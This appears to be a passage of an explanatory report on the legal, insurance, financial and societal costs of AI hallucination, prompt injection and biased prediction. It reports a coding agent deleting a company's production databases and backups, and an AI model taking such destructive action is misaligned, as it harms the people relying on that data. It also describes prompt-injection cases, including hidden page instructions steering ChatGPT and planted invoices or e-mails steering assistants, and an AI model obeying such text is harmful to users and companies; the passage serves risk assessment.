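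Other states already regulate AI in employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so its law covers disparate impact whatever the federal government does. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years and allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias.

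| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Hallucination | Prompt injection | Biased prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, through accuracy | Yes, through cybersecurity | Yes, through data checks |
| AI Act: fundamental rights assessment | Starts December 2027 | Only if it threatens rights | Only if it threatens rights | Yes |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | In force | Only on a large scale | Yes, through testing and security | Only on a large scale |
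| GDPR | In force | If it concerns a real person | If it exposes personal data | Partly, through limits on automated decisions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after December 9, 2026 | If it causes injury or damage | If it causes injury or damage | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | Starts January 2027 | Only within a covered decision | Only within a covered decision | Yes, mainly through notice and review |
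| Illinois and California employment rules | In force | No | No | Yes |

Most of these rules don't apply to the refund chatbot. It isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the company's main duty under that law is to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot invents a refund policy, the customer has to rely on consumer law or a claim like Moffatt's.

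## What do the failures cost in money and reputation, and what do insurers cover?

Compensation like Moffatt's is only part of what a failure costs. The full bill can have five components:

- compensation, including refunds and settlements
- penalties, such as fines and court sanctions
- repair, which covers investigating the failure, fixing the system and doing its work by hand in the meantime
- lost sales, when customers leave or a service is out of action
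- dearer insurance and finance, if insurers, lenders or investors come to see the company as riskier

Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund chatbot promises 40 customers refunds of $100 each that the policy doesn't allow. Honouring the promises costs $4,000. Staff spend 60 hours, at $50 an hour, finding the conversations and correcting the chatbot, which costs another $3,000. If the dispute drives away ten customers who would each have brought in another $300 of profit, the company loses $3,000 more. The total loss is $10,000, and a risk register that listed only the refunds would leave out 60% of it.

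The mix of costs depends on the failure. A prompt injection can add the costs of stolen money, a forensic investigation and notices to everyone whose data leaked. A biased model may have to be replaced, and a whole group of applicants may bring claims at the same time.

### What surveys say about losses

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY published a widely quoted survey of 975 senior executives at large companies, 99% of whom reported financial losses from AI-related risks. Almost two-thirds put the loss above $1 million, and EY estimated the average at $4.4 million. EY paid for the survey and sells advice on managing these risks. The executives estimated their own losses, and the risks included breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals as well as biased output. The average therefore doesn't measure the cost of a hallucination, a prompt injection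 or a biased prediction.

IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches uses a narrower definition. The Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM, studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach, and 13% of them reported a breach of an AI model or application. Because the sample included only breached organisations, this figure can't be used as the chance that a typical company will suffer such a breach. The category also includes more than prompt injection.

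For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report commissioned by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than half of the respondents named cybersecurity as a top concern about generative AI, followed by liability to customers and partners, then disruption. Reputational damage ranked lower. Over 90% wanted insurance for AI risks, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers show concern and demand for insurance, but they don't measure how much money companies have lost.

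Insurance claims should be better evidence, since an insurer normally checks a loss before paying for it, but few claims are public. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites the insurer Coalition's analysis of nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025. Chatbots featured in 5% of the web privacy claims, or at most ten claims. Those claims alleged that the chatbot's supplier had intercepted conversations without consent, not that the chatbot had given false answers.

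Lists of famous cases are a poor guide to what these failures cost. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses from C$812 to $1.5 billion. The lowest is Moffatt's award with interest and fees, and the highest is Anthropic's copyright settlement. The list also includes a $25 million fraud in which criminals impersonated executives with deepfake video. Neither the settlement nor the fraud involved hallucination, prompt injection or biased prediction. The remaining entries are Moffatt's small award and a $110 million defamation claim against Google that no court has decided.

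None of this supports an average cost for any of the three failures. An assessor will get a more useful estimate from the company's own refunds, staff hours and customer records, even if they cover only a few incidents.

### Deloitte's partial refund

The Deloitte Australia case shows what a hallucination can cost even without a lawsuit. Australia's employment department had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

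In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It disclosed in the corrected report that the team had used a generative AI model, but didn't publicly blame the model for the errors. The department said the recommendations were unchanged.

The refund was less than the value of the contract, but it doesn't include the hours that Deloitte and the department spent rechecking the report. It also excludes any work Deloitte later lost to other firms, which could matter far more to a consultancy than one instalment.

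### Reputation and share prices

Bad publicity costs a company money only when people act on it, as when customers cancel, partners demand stricter terms or investors sell their shares. A company can estimate how many cancellations a failure caused by comparing the cancellation rate among customers who experienced it with the rate among similar customers who didn't. Outside researchers rarely have those records, so they tend to study share prices.

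The usual method is an event study. It compares a share's actual return on the day of the news with the return that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is its usual return when the market is flat.

In the best-known example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after Reuters reported a mistake in an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard. Bard's sample answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares would otherwise have matched the index (α = 0, β = 1),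 the abnormal return was −6.6%.

The episode shows that investors can react sharply when a false answer seems to reveal something about a company's prospects. It can't show how much of the fall the false answer caused, because Microsoft had presented its own chatbot-assisted search engine the day before, and Google held a disappointing launch event on the same day as the Reuters report. The $100 billion was a drop in Alphabet's market value, not a payment, and the shares had recovered the loss by May. A retailer whose chatbot misstates a refund rule has little reason to expect a similar fall, because its investors aren't judging it on the quality of its AI.

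Evidence from larger samples is limited. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already priced in the risk, but companies that disclose risks may also differ in other ways.

The closest evidence on the cost of prompt injection concerns cyber incidents in general. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) examined companies that had reported a serious incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Their share prices fell on average between the day before the report and five trading days after it, with larger falls at small companies. These are plain percentage changes, so they include any movement of the whole market.

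Adjusting for the market can skew damage estimates when bad news for one company is good news for another. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and comparing Intel with that index exaggerates the damage. This problem is likely to be common because AI news often affects rivals, suppliers and customers together.

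A lasting loss of confidence could also raise a company's financing costs by increasing the return that investors demand. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, sorted into the MIT AI Risk Repository's subject categories. Shares that moved most closely with news in the misinformation category earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those at the other extreme, after adjustment for other known influences, but results differed for other categories. The misinformation measure also tends to rise with attention from policymakers and clearer regulation, so the result doesn't mean that a company whose chatbot hallucinates pays more to raise money.

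### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as such a risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk grew from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, although many statements were generic or said little about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

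Even when companies disclose more, investors may not learn about actual failures. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to company filings made before and after them. For half of the incidents, the company had not named that type of risk, such as false information or discrimination, at either time.

Companies disclosed the risks behind hallucination and prompt injection more often than the risk of bias. They left 30% to 42% of incidents undisclosed in each of the categories that include false information and security vulnerabilities, compared with 55% to 64% for discrimination and several similar categories. The gap has narrowed, since the undisclosed share in the second group fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% afterwards. But the standard for disclosure was lenient, because a general warning about a type of risk counted even if it didn't describe what happened.

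Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked a year of later filings for 307 incidents at 21 companies and found specific mentions of four, or about 1.3%. The omissions aren't necessarily unlawful, since one false answer may be trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. An assessor can learn from these filings which risks other companies worry about, but not how often the failures occur.

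### Which policy pays?

Insurers sort claims by the kind of harm and how it happened, not by whether AI was involved, so claims arising from hallucination, prompt injection and biased prediction fall under different policies.

| Failure and example | Policy to try first | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a consultant's report cites invented sources | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Does unchecked AI output count as the insured service? |
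| Hallucination: a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime | Media liability, or the defamation part of general liability | Does an AI exclusion apply? |
| Biased prediction: a model rejects older job applicants | Employment practices liability for the employer, errors and omissions for the vendor | Did the company test for bias as the insurer required? |
| Prompt injection: an e-mail makes an assistant leak customer records | Cyber | Did the attacker gain "unauthorised access"? |
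| Prompt injection: an invoice makes an assistant pay a fraudster | Crime or cyber | Does cover for deceiving an employee extend to deceiving software? |

The access question arises because the assistant already has permission to read the records, so the attacker may never break into anything. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still expect most such incidents to remain cyber claims, since cyber insurers are familiar with stolen data and compromised passwords. They also expect specialist AI policies to add cover for the model's own errors.

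Cyber insurance is less suited to errors that involve no attacker. CyberCube, a company that models insurance risk, points out that AI can cause harm through flawed output even when it works exactly as designed. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes how a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds in April 2026. There was no malware or intruder, so a policy that required one wouldn't have covered the loss.

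One event can also involve several policies. In *Ill-Fitting AI Coverage* (Banham, 2025), Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that actual AI cases had affected eight different policies. If a planted invoice makes the bookkeeping firm's assistant send away a client's money, the firm might notify its crime, cyber and professional liability insurers, and each could argue that another should pay.

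The firm will also need evidence. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes three things a company must establish: what the AI system had permission to do, what it did, and a loss of a kind the policy covers. If the company can't establish all three, it bears the loss. An insurance payment may therefore depend on the same logs that help staff tell an injection from a hallucination.

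### Affirmative cover, silent cover and exclusions

An insurance policy can treat losses caused by AI in three ways. It can expressly cover them (affirmative cover), exclude them, or do neither (silent cover). Under silent cover, the outcome depends on how a court reads wording that predates the technology.

Most exposure is still silent, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* puts the share at more than 90%. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry regard the warnings as overblown and part of a sales campaign. But insurers have faced a similar problem before. According to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*, they discovered about 20 years ago that ordinary policies covered hacking losses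 they had never priced, and they responded with exclusions and a separate market in cyber insurance.

The AI exclusions that have attracted most attention come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard wording for US insurers. (The office shares the initials ISO with the standards body behind ISO 31000 but has no connection with it.) Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three optional forms to general liability policies:

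- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if they arise out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** applies to separate cover for products and completed work.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that the exclusion was in wide use. The exclusion, CG 40 47, defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses. A company could therefore lose its cover if its chatbot defames someone or gives instructions that lead to an injury.

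The forms matter less for many losses in this field because general liability insurance doesn't usually pay for a purely financial loss, such as a mistaken refund, and hiring discrimination and data theft normally belong under other policies. A scoring model that ranks applicants may also fall outside the definition, although an insurer could argue that a score is a "response".

CSIS quotes a broader exclusion, filed by the insurer W. R. Berkley, that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a claimant's unproven allegation that AI was involved could be enough to remove cover. The exclusion also applies to directors' and professional liability policies, which are more likely than general liability policies to cover claims over a false report.

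CSIS also cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Some approved exclusions may not be in use. AIG, for example, secured approval but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Specialist policies cover some of these losses, with limits of up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. Those limits would be ample for the refund chatbot case but not for a large vendor facing claims from millions of applicants.

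### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of this market, as it stood in May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues such as OWASP's, and 26 insurance items. Fourteen of the items are AI products or additions to existing policies, six are established types of policy such as cyber, and six are sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination of threat and item from public material and settled disagreements by discussion. Language models were used to help find sources.

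The grid has 55 × 26 = 1,430 cells. In 969 of them, the insurance had nothing to do with the threat or the public evidence was insufficient. The other 461 divide as follows:

| Position | Cells | Share of cells with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

Each cell counts equally, whatever the size of the insurer or the threat, so the counts do not mean that insurers now cover about half of AI risk. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 affirmative cells. Verisk's exclusions account for only three cells because the researchers counted only threats that the published wording directly captures, but any US insurer that uses Verisk's forms can adopt these exclusions. Berkley's exclusion accounts for 39 cells, and exclusions for architects, engineers and similar professions account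 for another 33.

The threats also overlap. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate rows, as do several attacks on the tools that agents use, so a product that covers attacks on agents has many affirmative cells for closely related events.

CSIS reproduces a Geneva Association table, adapted from Aon's work, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight main types of corporate insurance. Of its 112 cells, 13 show cover as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. This gives almost the opposite impression to the grid by Leung and colleagues, but specialist AI products make up much of that grid and have no columns in the Geneva Association table. The two results are compatible because a company can buy cover for many AI losses but probably doesn't have it under its ordinary policies.

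Hallucination has some of the broadest affirmative cover, with eight of the 26 items. Armilla sells liability insurance, which pays when a customer claims against the policyholder. Munich Re's aiSure backs a guarantee that an AI supplier gives its customers, and pays when the model performs worse than promised.

Leung and colleagues based all these codes on public marketing and regulatory filings, not on claims paid. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", they coded the cell as affirmative without seeing the contract. They therefore treat 52.7% as an upper bound and expect a count based on policy wording to be much lower. None of the AI products had a published loss record.

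The amount of cover is also a poor guide to how often a failure happens. In a follow-up, members of the same team compared the threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy as the world changes, had seven affirmative cells and no recorded incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative cells. Drift is unlikely to make the news, so its count of zero is probably partly due to underreporting.

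### What makes a failure insurable?

Insurers have long used criteria from the actuary Baruch Berliner to judge whether they can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condensed them into six and applied them to several AI threats, including the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Bias | Lethal trifecta | Failure of a shared model |
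|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met | Partly | Met |
| Insurers can assess probability and severity | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Losses are independent | Met | Partly | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Customers can afford a premium that pays for the losses | Met | Partly | Partly | Not met |
| Losses don't stem from intent or carelessness that insurance encourages | Met | Met | Partly | Met |

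Hallucination meets all six criteria in this scheme. A company can't predict which answers will be false, but it can estimate from a sample how many will be. The policy limit caps each claim, and several insurers already quote a price.

Jia and colleagues are less optimistic about generative AI in general. They single out very large possible losses, large average losses and information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more than the insurer about its own use of AI. Information asymmetry applies directly to hallucination, because a company knows whether its staff really check the chatbot's answers, while its insurer may see only a questionnaire. The six criteria don't list information asymmetry separately, which may be one reason hallucination does so well on them.

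The "met" rating for independence is also debatable. Churilov found that five models invented the same 104 software packages, so companies that use different models can still make the same mistake.

Bias is harder to insure because a biased model repeats its error for everyone it assesses. One flaw can lead to a class action instead of a single claim, and it can affect several employers if they use the same vendor's model. The size of the loss also depends on legal questions that courts haven't settled, such as the vendor's liability in *Mobley*. Leung and colleagues consider bias insurable if the company has controls, and employment insurers increasingly ask for documentation of those controls.

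The lethal trifecta only partly meets the first criterion because, although chance affects when an attacker arrives, the company chose to give its agent all three properties. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend removing one of them before looking for insurance. An insurer could still cover data stolen this way. It could also offer a lower premium, or any cover at all, only if the agent can't send data out, but insurers don't appear to price that choice into current products.

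### When one model fails many companies

Ordinary insurance depends on claims being independent of each other. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so it can prepare for a bad year with a modest reserve.

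Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model and claim only when it fails. Claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Dividing the customers equally among three models would reduce the cost of one failure to about $333 million, still 33 times the average annual claims. Three is realistic, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

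Each of the three failures could cause losses at many companies at once. A model update might introduce the same false medical advice into hundreds of products, or lower the scores of the same group of applicants at every employer that uses the model. An attacker who found wording that reliably hijacked one popular model could reuse it against many companies.

Insurers have arrangements for other disasters that hit many customers together, such as hurricanes. But a hurricane has a visible trigger, and its wind speed gives some indication of the damage. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has neither an outside trigger nor an obvious scale of severity. This makes it hard to design a catastrophe bond, in which investors bear the loss if a measurable event occurs. A six-hour outage might cost customers almost nothing, while a subtle error unnoticed for a month could cost them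 a great deal.

No public product in their study covers the combined losses across many insured companies. They expect customers to rely first on contractual protection from providers and a second model, then on pools in which similar companies insure one another. Shared reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and government support would come later, if at all. Provider contracts offer limited help for now. According to CSIS, the large developers protect customers against some copyright claims but generally cap other liability at 12 months of fees.

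Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion of direct damage, then several trillion dollars of lost output as insurers withdraw and businesses stop using the technology. The scenario illustrates how losses could grow and isn't a forecast, since no comparable event has occurred.

The same report advises insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider until they can price them. That would protect insurers but leave a company without cover when the same failure affected many others. A company that depends on one model should therefore check its policy for such an exclusion. It should also find out whether it could switch to another provider by testing its system with that provider's model, because a second contract is of little use without that test.

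## What harm do the failures do to society?

Most people affected by a failing model have no insurance policy and may never find out what went wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI assistant answers 100 million questions a day and 1% of the answers are false. If one false answer in 1,000 costs somebody $50, the assistant causes about $18 million of losses a year. But those losses are spread across 365,000 people, few of whom would sue over $50.

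Small failures can also add up without reaching so many people. A biased model does more damage if it rejects the same person for every job than if it spreads its mistakes across many applicants. And a single false statement can damage a source that others rely on, as when a scientific paper cites a study that doesn't exist and later authors copy the reference.

A company's own assessment can miss nearly all of this harm because the cost falls on outsiders (economists call such a cost an externality). The company in the example would bear almost none of the $18 million. Its complaint records would also contain little evidence of the harm, because many people affected by AI never use the product. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for such harms on the discussion site Reddit. They used a language model to search 5.7 million posts written between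 January 2025 and June 2026, and it picked out about 575,000 as being about harm from AI. That total includes fears as well as actual injuries, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. When the researchers checked a sample of the selected posts, they found that about 30% had been included by mistake.

### False answers about the news

One of the largest tests of AI answers about the news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

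They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the average considerably. Without it, the overall figure would be about 34%.

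None of these percentages measures hallucination alone. The accuracy figure includes outdated information as well as invented claims. The sourcing figure combines hallucinated claims that the cited source didn't support with answers that gave no source. In one answer, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It also altered a quotation from the segment, and a listener could reasonably blame Radio France for both errors.

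The results varied widely by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. They didn't rate search results or human-written articles for comparison, so the study can't show whether people would have been better informed without the assistants. The journalists also worked for broadcasters that compete with the assistants for an audience.

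The assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of their answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round of research, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second.

The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Two tests from August 2026 are more recent but narrower. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published articles about them. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to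 challenge the false claims, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The two results are compatible because a chatbot can make many mistakes and still be more reliable than a search engine.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors if more people use AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes surveys in which the share of people who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. If each user asked the same number of questions throughout, the error rate would have had to fall by 71% between 2024 and 2026 to keep the number of false answers constant.

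### Has public trust fallen?

Trust in news has fallen, but there is little evidence that hallucination is the reason. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of people said they trusted the news generally, the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the past year, so the two trends overlap.

Other explanations fit the record low in trust in news better than AI failures do. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that many people dislike how publishers cover long-running stories such as immigration and inflation, while trust in most individual news brands has held up. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) links the public's unease to political and economic turbulence as well as technology. Nine in ten people don't use chatbots for news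 in a given week, although some of them see AI summaries in search results.

The EBU cites a survey in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The respondents were predicting their own reactions, so the survey does not measure an actual loss of trust.

People who do use AI may trust it too much. Simon reports that 72% of those who used it for news trusted the answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a lower figure, 44%, from the Reuters Institute's other survey, which covered different countries. The article also reports that only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources. According to Press Gazette, only about a fifth of the whole population trusts chatbots' answers.

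The surveys therefore support the claim that AI errors reach more people than before, but not the claim that those errors have reduced public trust. Testing whether the errors reduce trust would require following the same people over time, or showing false AI answers to a randomly chosen group and measuring its trust afterwards.

### Invented references in science

Later research depends on scientific papers, and some papers now cite works that don't exist. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had confirmed 100 invented citations that peer reviewers had passed. They appeared in 51 of 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

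If each paper had 40 references (an assumption), the 100 invented references would be about one in 2,000, a tiny share. The conference's organisers also pointed out that a false reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. However, GPTZero counted only the cases it could confirm. A single conference in a field with many heavy AI users also may not represent science in general.

Citations were unreliable long before chatbots. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined earlier studies and found that about 25% of the citations checked misrepresented the work they cited, with major errors in about 12%. A careful reader could discover these mistakes by reading the cited work, which is impossible when the reference is invented. But invented references are easier for software to catch, and publishers could remove most of them by checking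 every reference against a database before publication.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Biased prediction can do much more damage when a government acts on it. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and ordered many to repay large sums. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

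A risk classification model was one of several causes of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used it from 2013 to score benefit applications. The model had learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and an official reviewed the new applications it scored highest. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and that the official wasn't told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

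Officials stopped payments while they investigated, and treated some groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childminding agency. They also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

Officials and courts applied the law in a way that turned small errors into ruinous debts. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove they had paid a €500 contribution might have to return the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019.

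Without the model, the repayment rule would still have ruined families whom officials selected in other ways, as it did before 2013. Under a proportionate rule, a wrongly flagged family would have faced delays and paperwork, which would still have been discriminatory but far less harmful. We know much more about which inputs the model used than about how many of the affected families it was the first to flag.

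The harm would also have been hidden in the authority's own accounts, because money wrongly recovered from parents looks like a success against fraud. The state bore the cost only when it began compensating victims, paying each at least €30,000.

### When every employer uses the same model

The Dutch parents could not turn to another tax authority. Job applicants can normally try another employer, but that helps less if the next employer uses the same model.

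Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, about 65% of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but the chance that all ten employers reject any given applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, 100 people are rejected by every employer and the other 900 are never wrongly rejected. Each employer makes about 100 mistaken rejections in both cases, so none could tell from its own records which case it was in.

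Lending works the same way, but mistakes are also harder to detect. If every lender relies on the same credit score, an applicant wrongly scored as too risky can't get a loan, and so can't prove the score wrong by repaying it.

Using different models only partly reduces the problem, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

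Better models may not help the people whom every model fails. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, speech and images. Across 11 datasets, every available system failed on some of the same inputs. When one system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that a competitor already handled correctly.

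The correlation between models is well established, but there is much less evidence of its effect on people's careers, because these studies measured errors on test data rather than rejections of real applicants. Employers also set different cut-offs and hold interviews, and those that share a vendor don't always share a model. Pymetrics, for example, builds a separate model for each client.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared model is bad overall. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers can make worse hires as a group by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. With separate methods, one employer can hire a good candidate whom another missed. But *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) finds that a shared algorithm can give more applicants their first choice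 of employer, although some individuals do worse. This average improvement does not help applicants whom every employer rejects.

### Planted text on public pages

Prompt injection could distort what many people read if an attacker planted instructions on a page that AI search tools often retrieve. In December 2024, Guardian reporters gave ChatGPT's search tool a fake product page containing negative reviews and hidden instructions to assess the product favourably, and ChatGPT did so.

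Companies have tried something similar for profit. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that also sent the visitor's assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies over two months. They didn't establish how many people clicked the buttons or received different advice as a result.

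Ordinary false content may work just as well as a hidden instruction. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating it. The assistants were following their users' instructions but relied on a bad source, so this wasn't prompt injection, and a filter that looks for hidden commands wouldn't have stopped it.

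Estimates of how often chatbots repeat planted propaganda vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that these references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little, and that deliberate manipulation of the models was a less likely explanation. NewsGuard had based its questions on claims already known to be on the network, which probably raised its figure.

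There is little evidence that planted instructions have harmed the public. The tests show that they can change individual answers, but nobody appears to have measured how many users have received a distorted answer or acted on one. A page containing such instructions can also affect only the questions for which the assistant retrieves it, so obscure subjects are more exposed than the day's main news.

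### Is hallucination a systemic risk?

The idea of systemic risk comes from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others. Hacker and colleagues argue that hallucination can be a systemic risk too. They look for four features: large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual injuries, damage that is hard to reverse, and connections that let it spread unpredictably. Hallucination becomes systemic when plausible falsehoods are so common that people lose trust in their sources of information and no longer share a basis of fact. A wrong birthday doesn't qualify, and in their view even the false murder accusation against the Norwegian man may not, if such cases remain exceptional.

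This argument fits fairly easily within the EU's Digital Services Act when a very large platform or search engine builds AI into its service, but the Act doesn't cover chatbots outside such services. False statements about candidates or voting procedures fall under the Act's protection of elections, and false statements about individuals fall under its protection of fundamental rights.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are a worse fit, because they tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hallucination rates have generally fallen as models improved, so the risk is, if anything, more typical of weaker models. Hacker and colleagues consider the counterargument that an advanced model's errors may do more harm because they are better written and come with convincing but misleading sources, but they think this offers "a narrow road" at best. The Act also requires a significant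 impact on the EU market, which is hard to show for damage to public debate.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists hallucination among the tendencies that developers must consider, but not among its four specified systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues therefore want legislators to drop the link to the most advanced models and the market test from the definition of systemic risk. They find that large-scale discrimination fits the existing definition better, partly because biased hiring and lending distort markets directly. They concede, however, that research on whether larger models are more biased is mixed.

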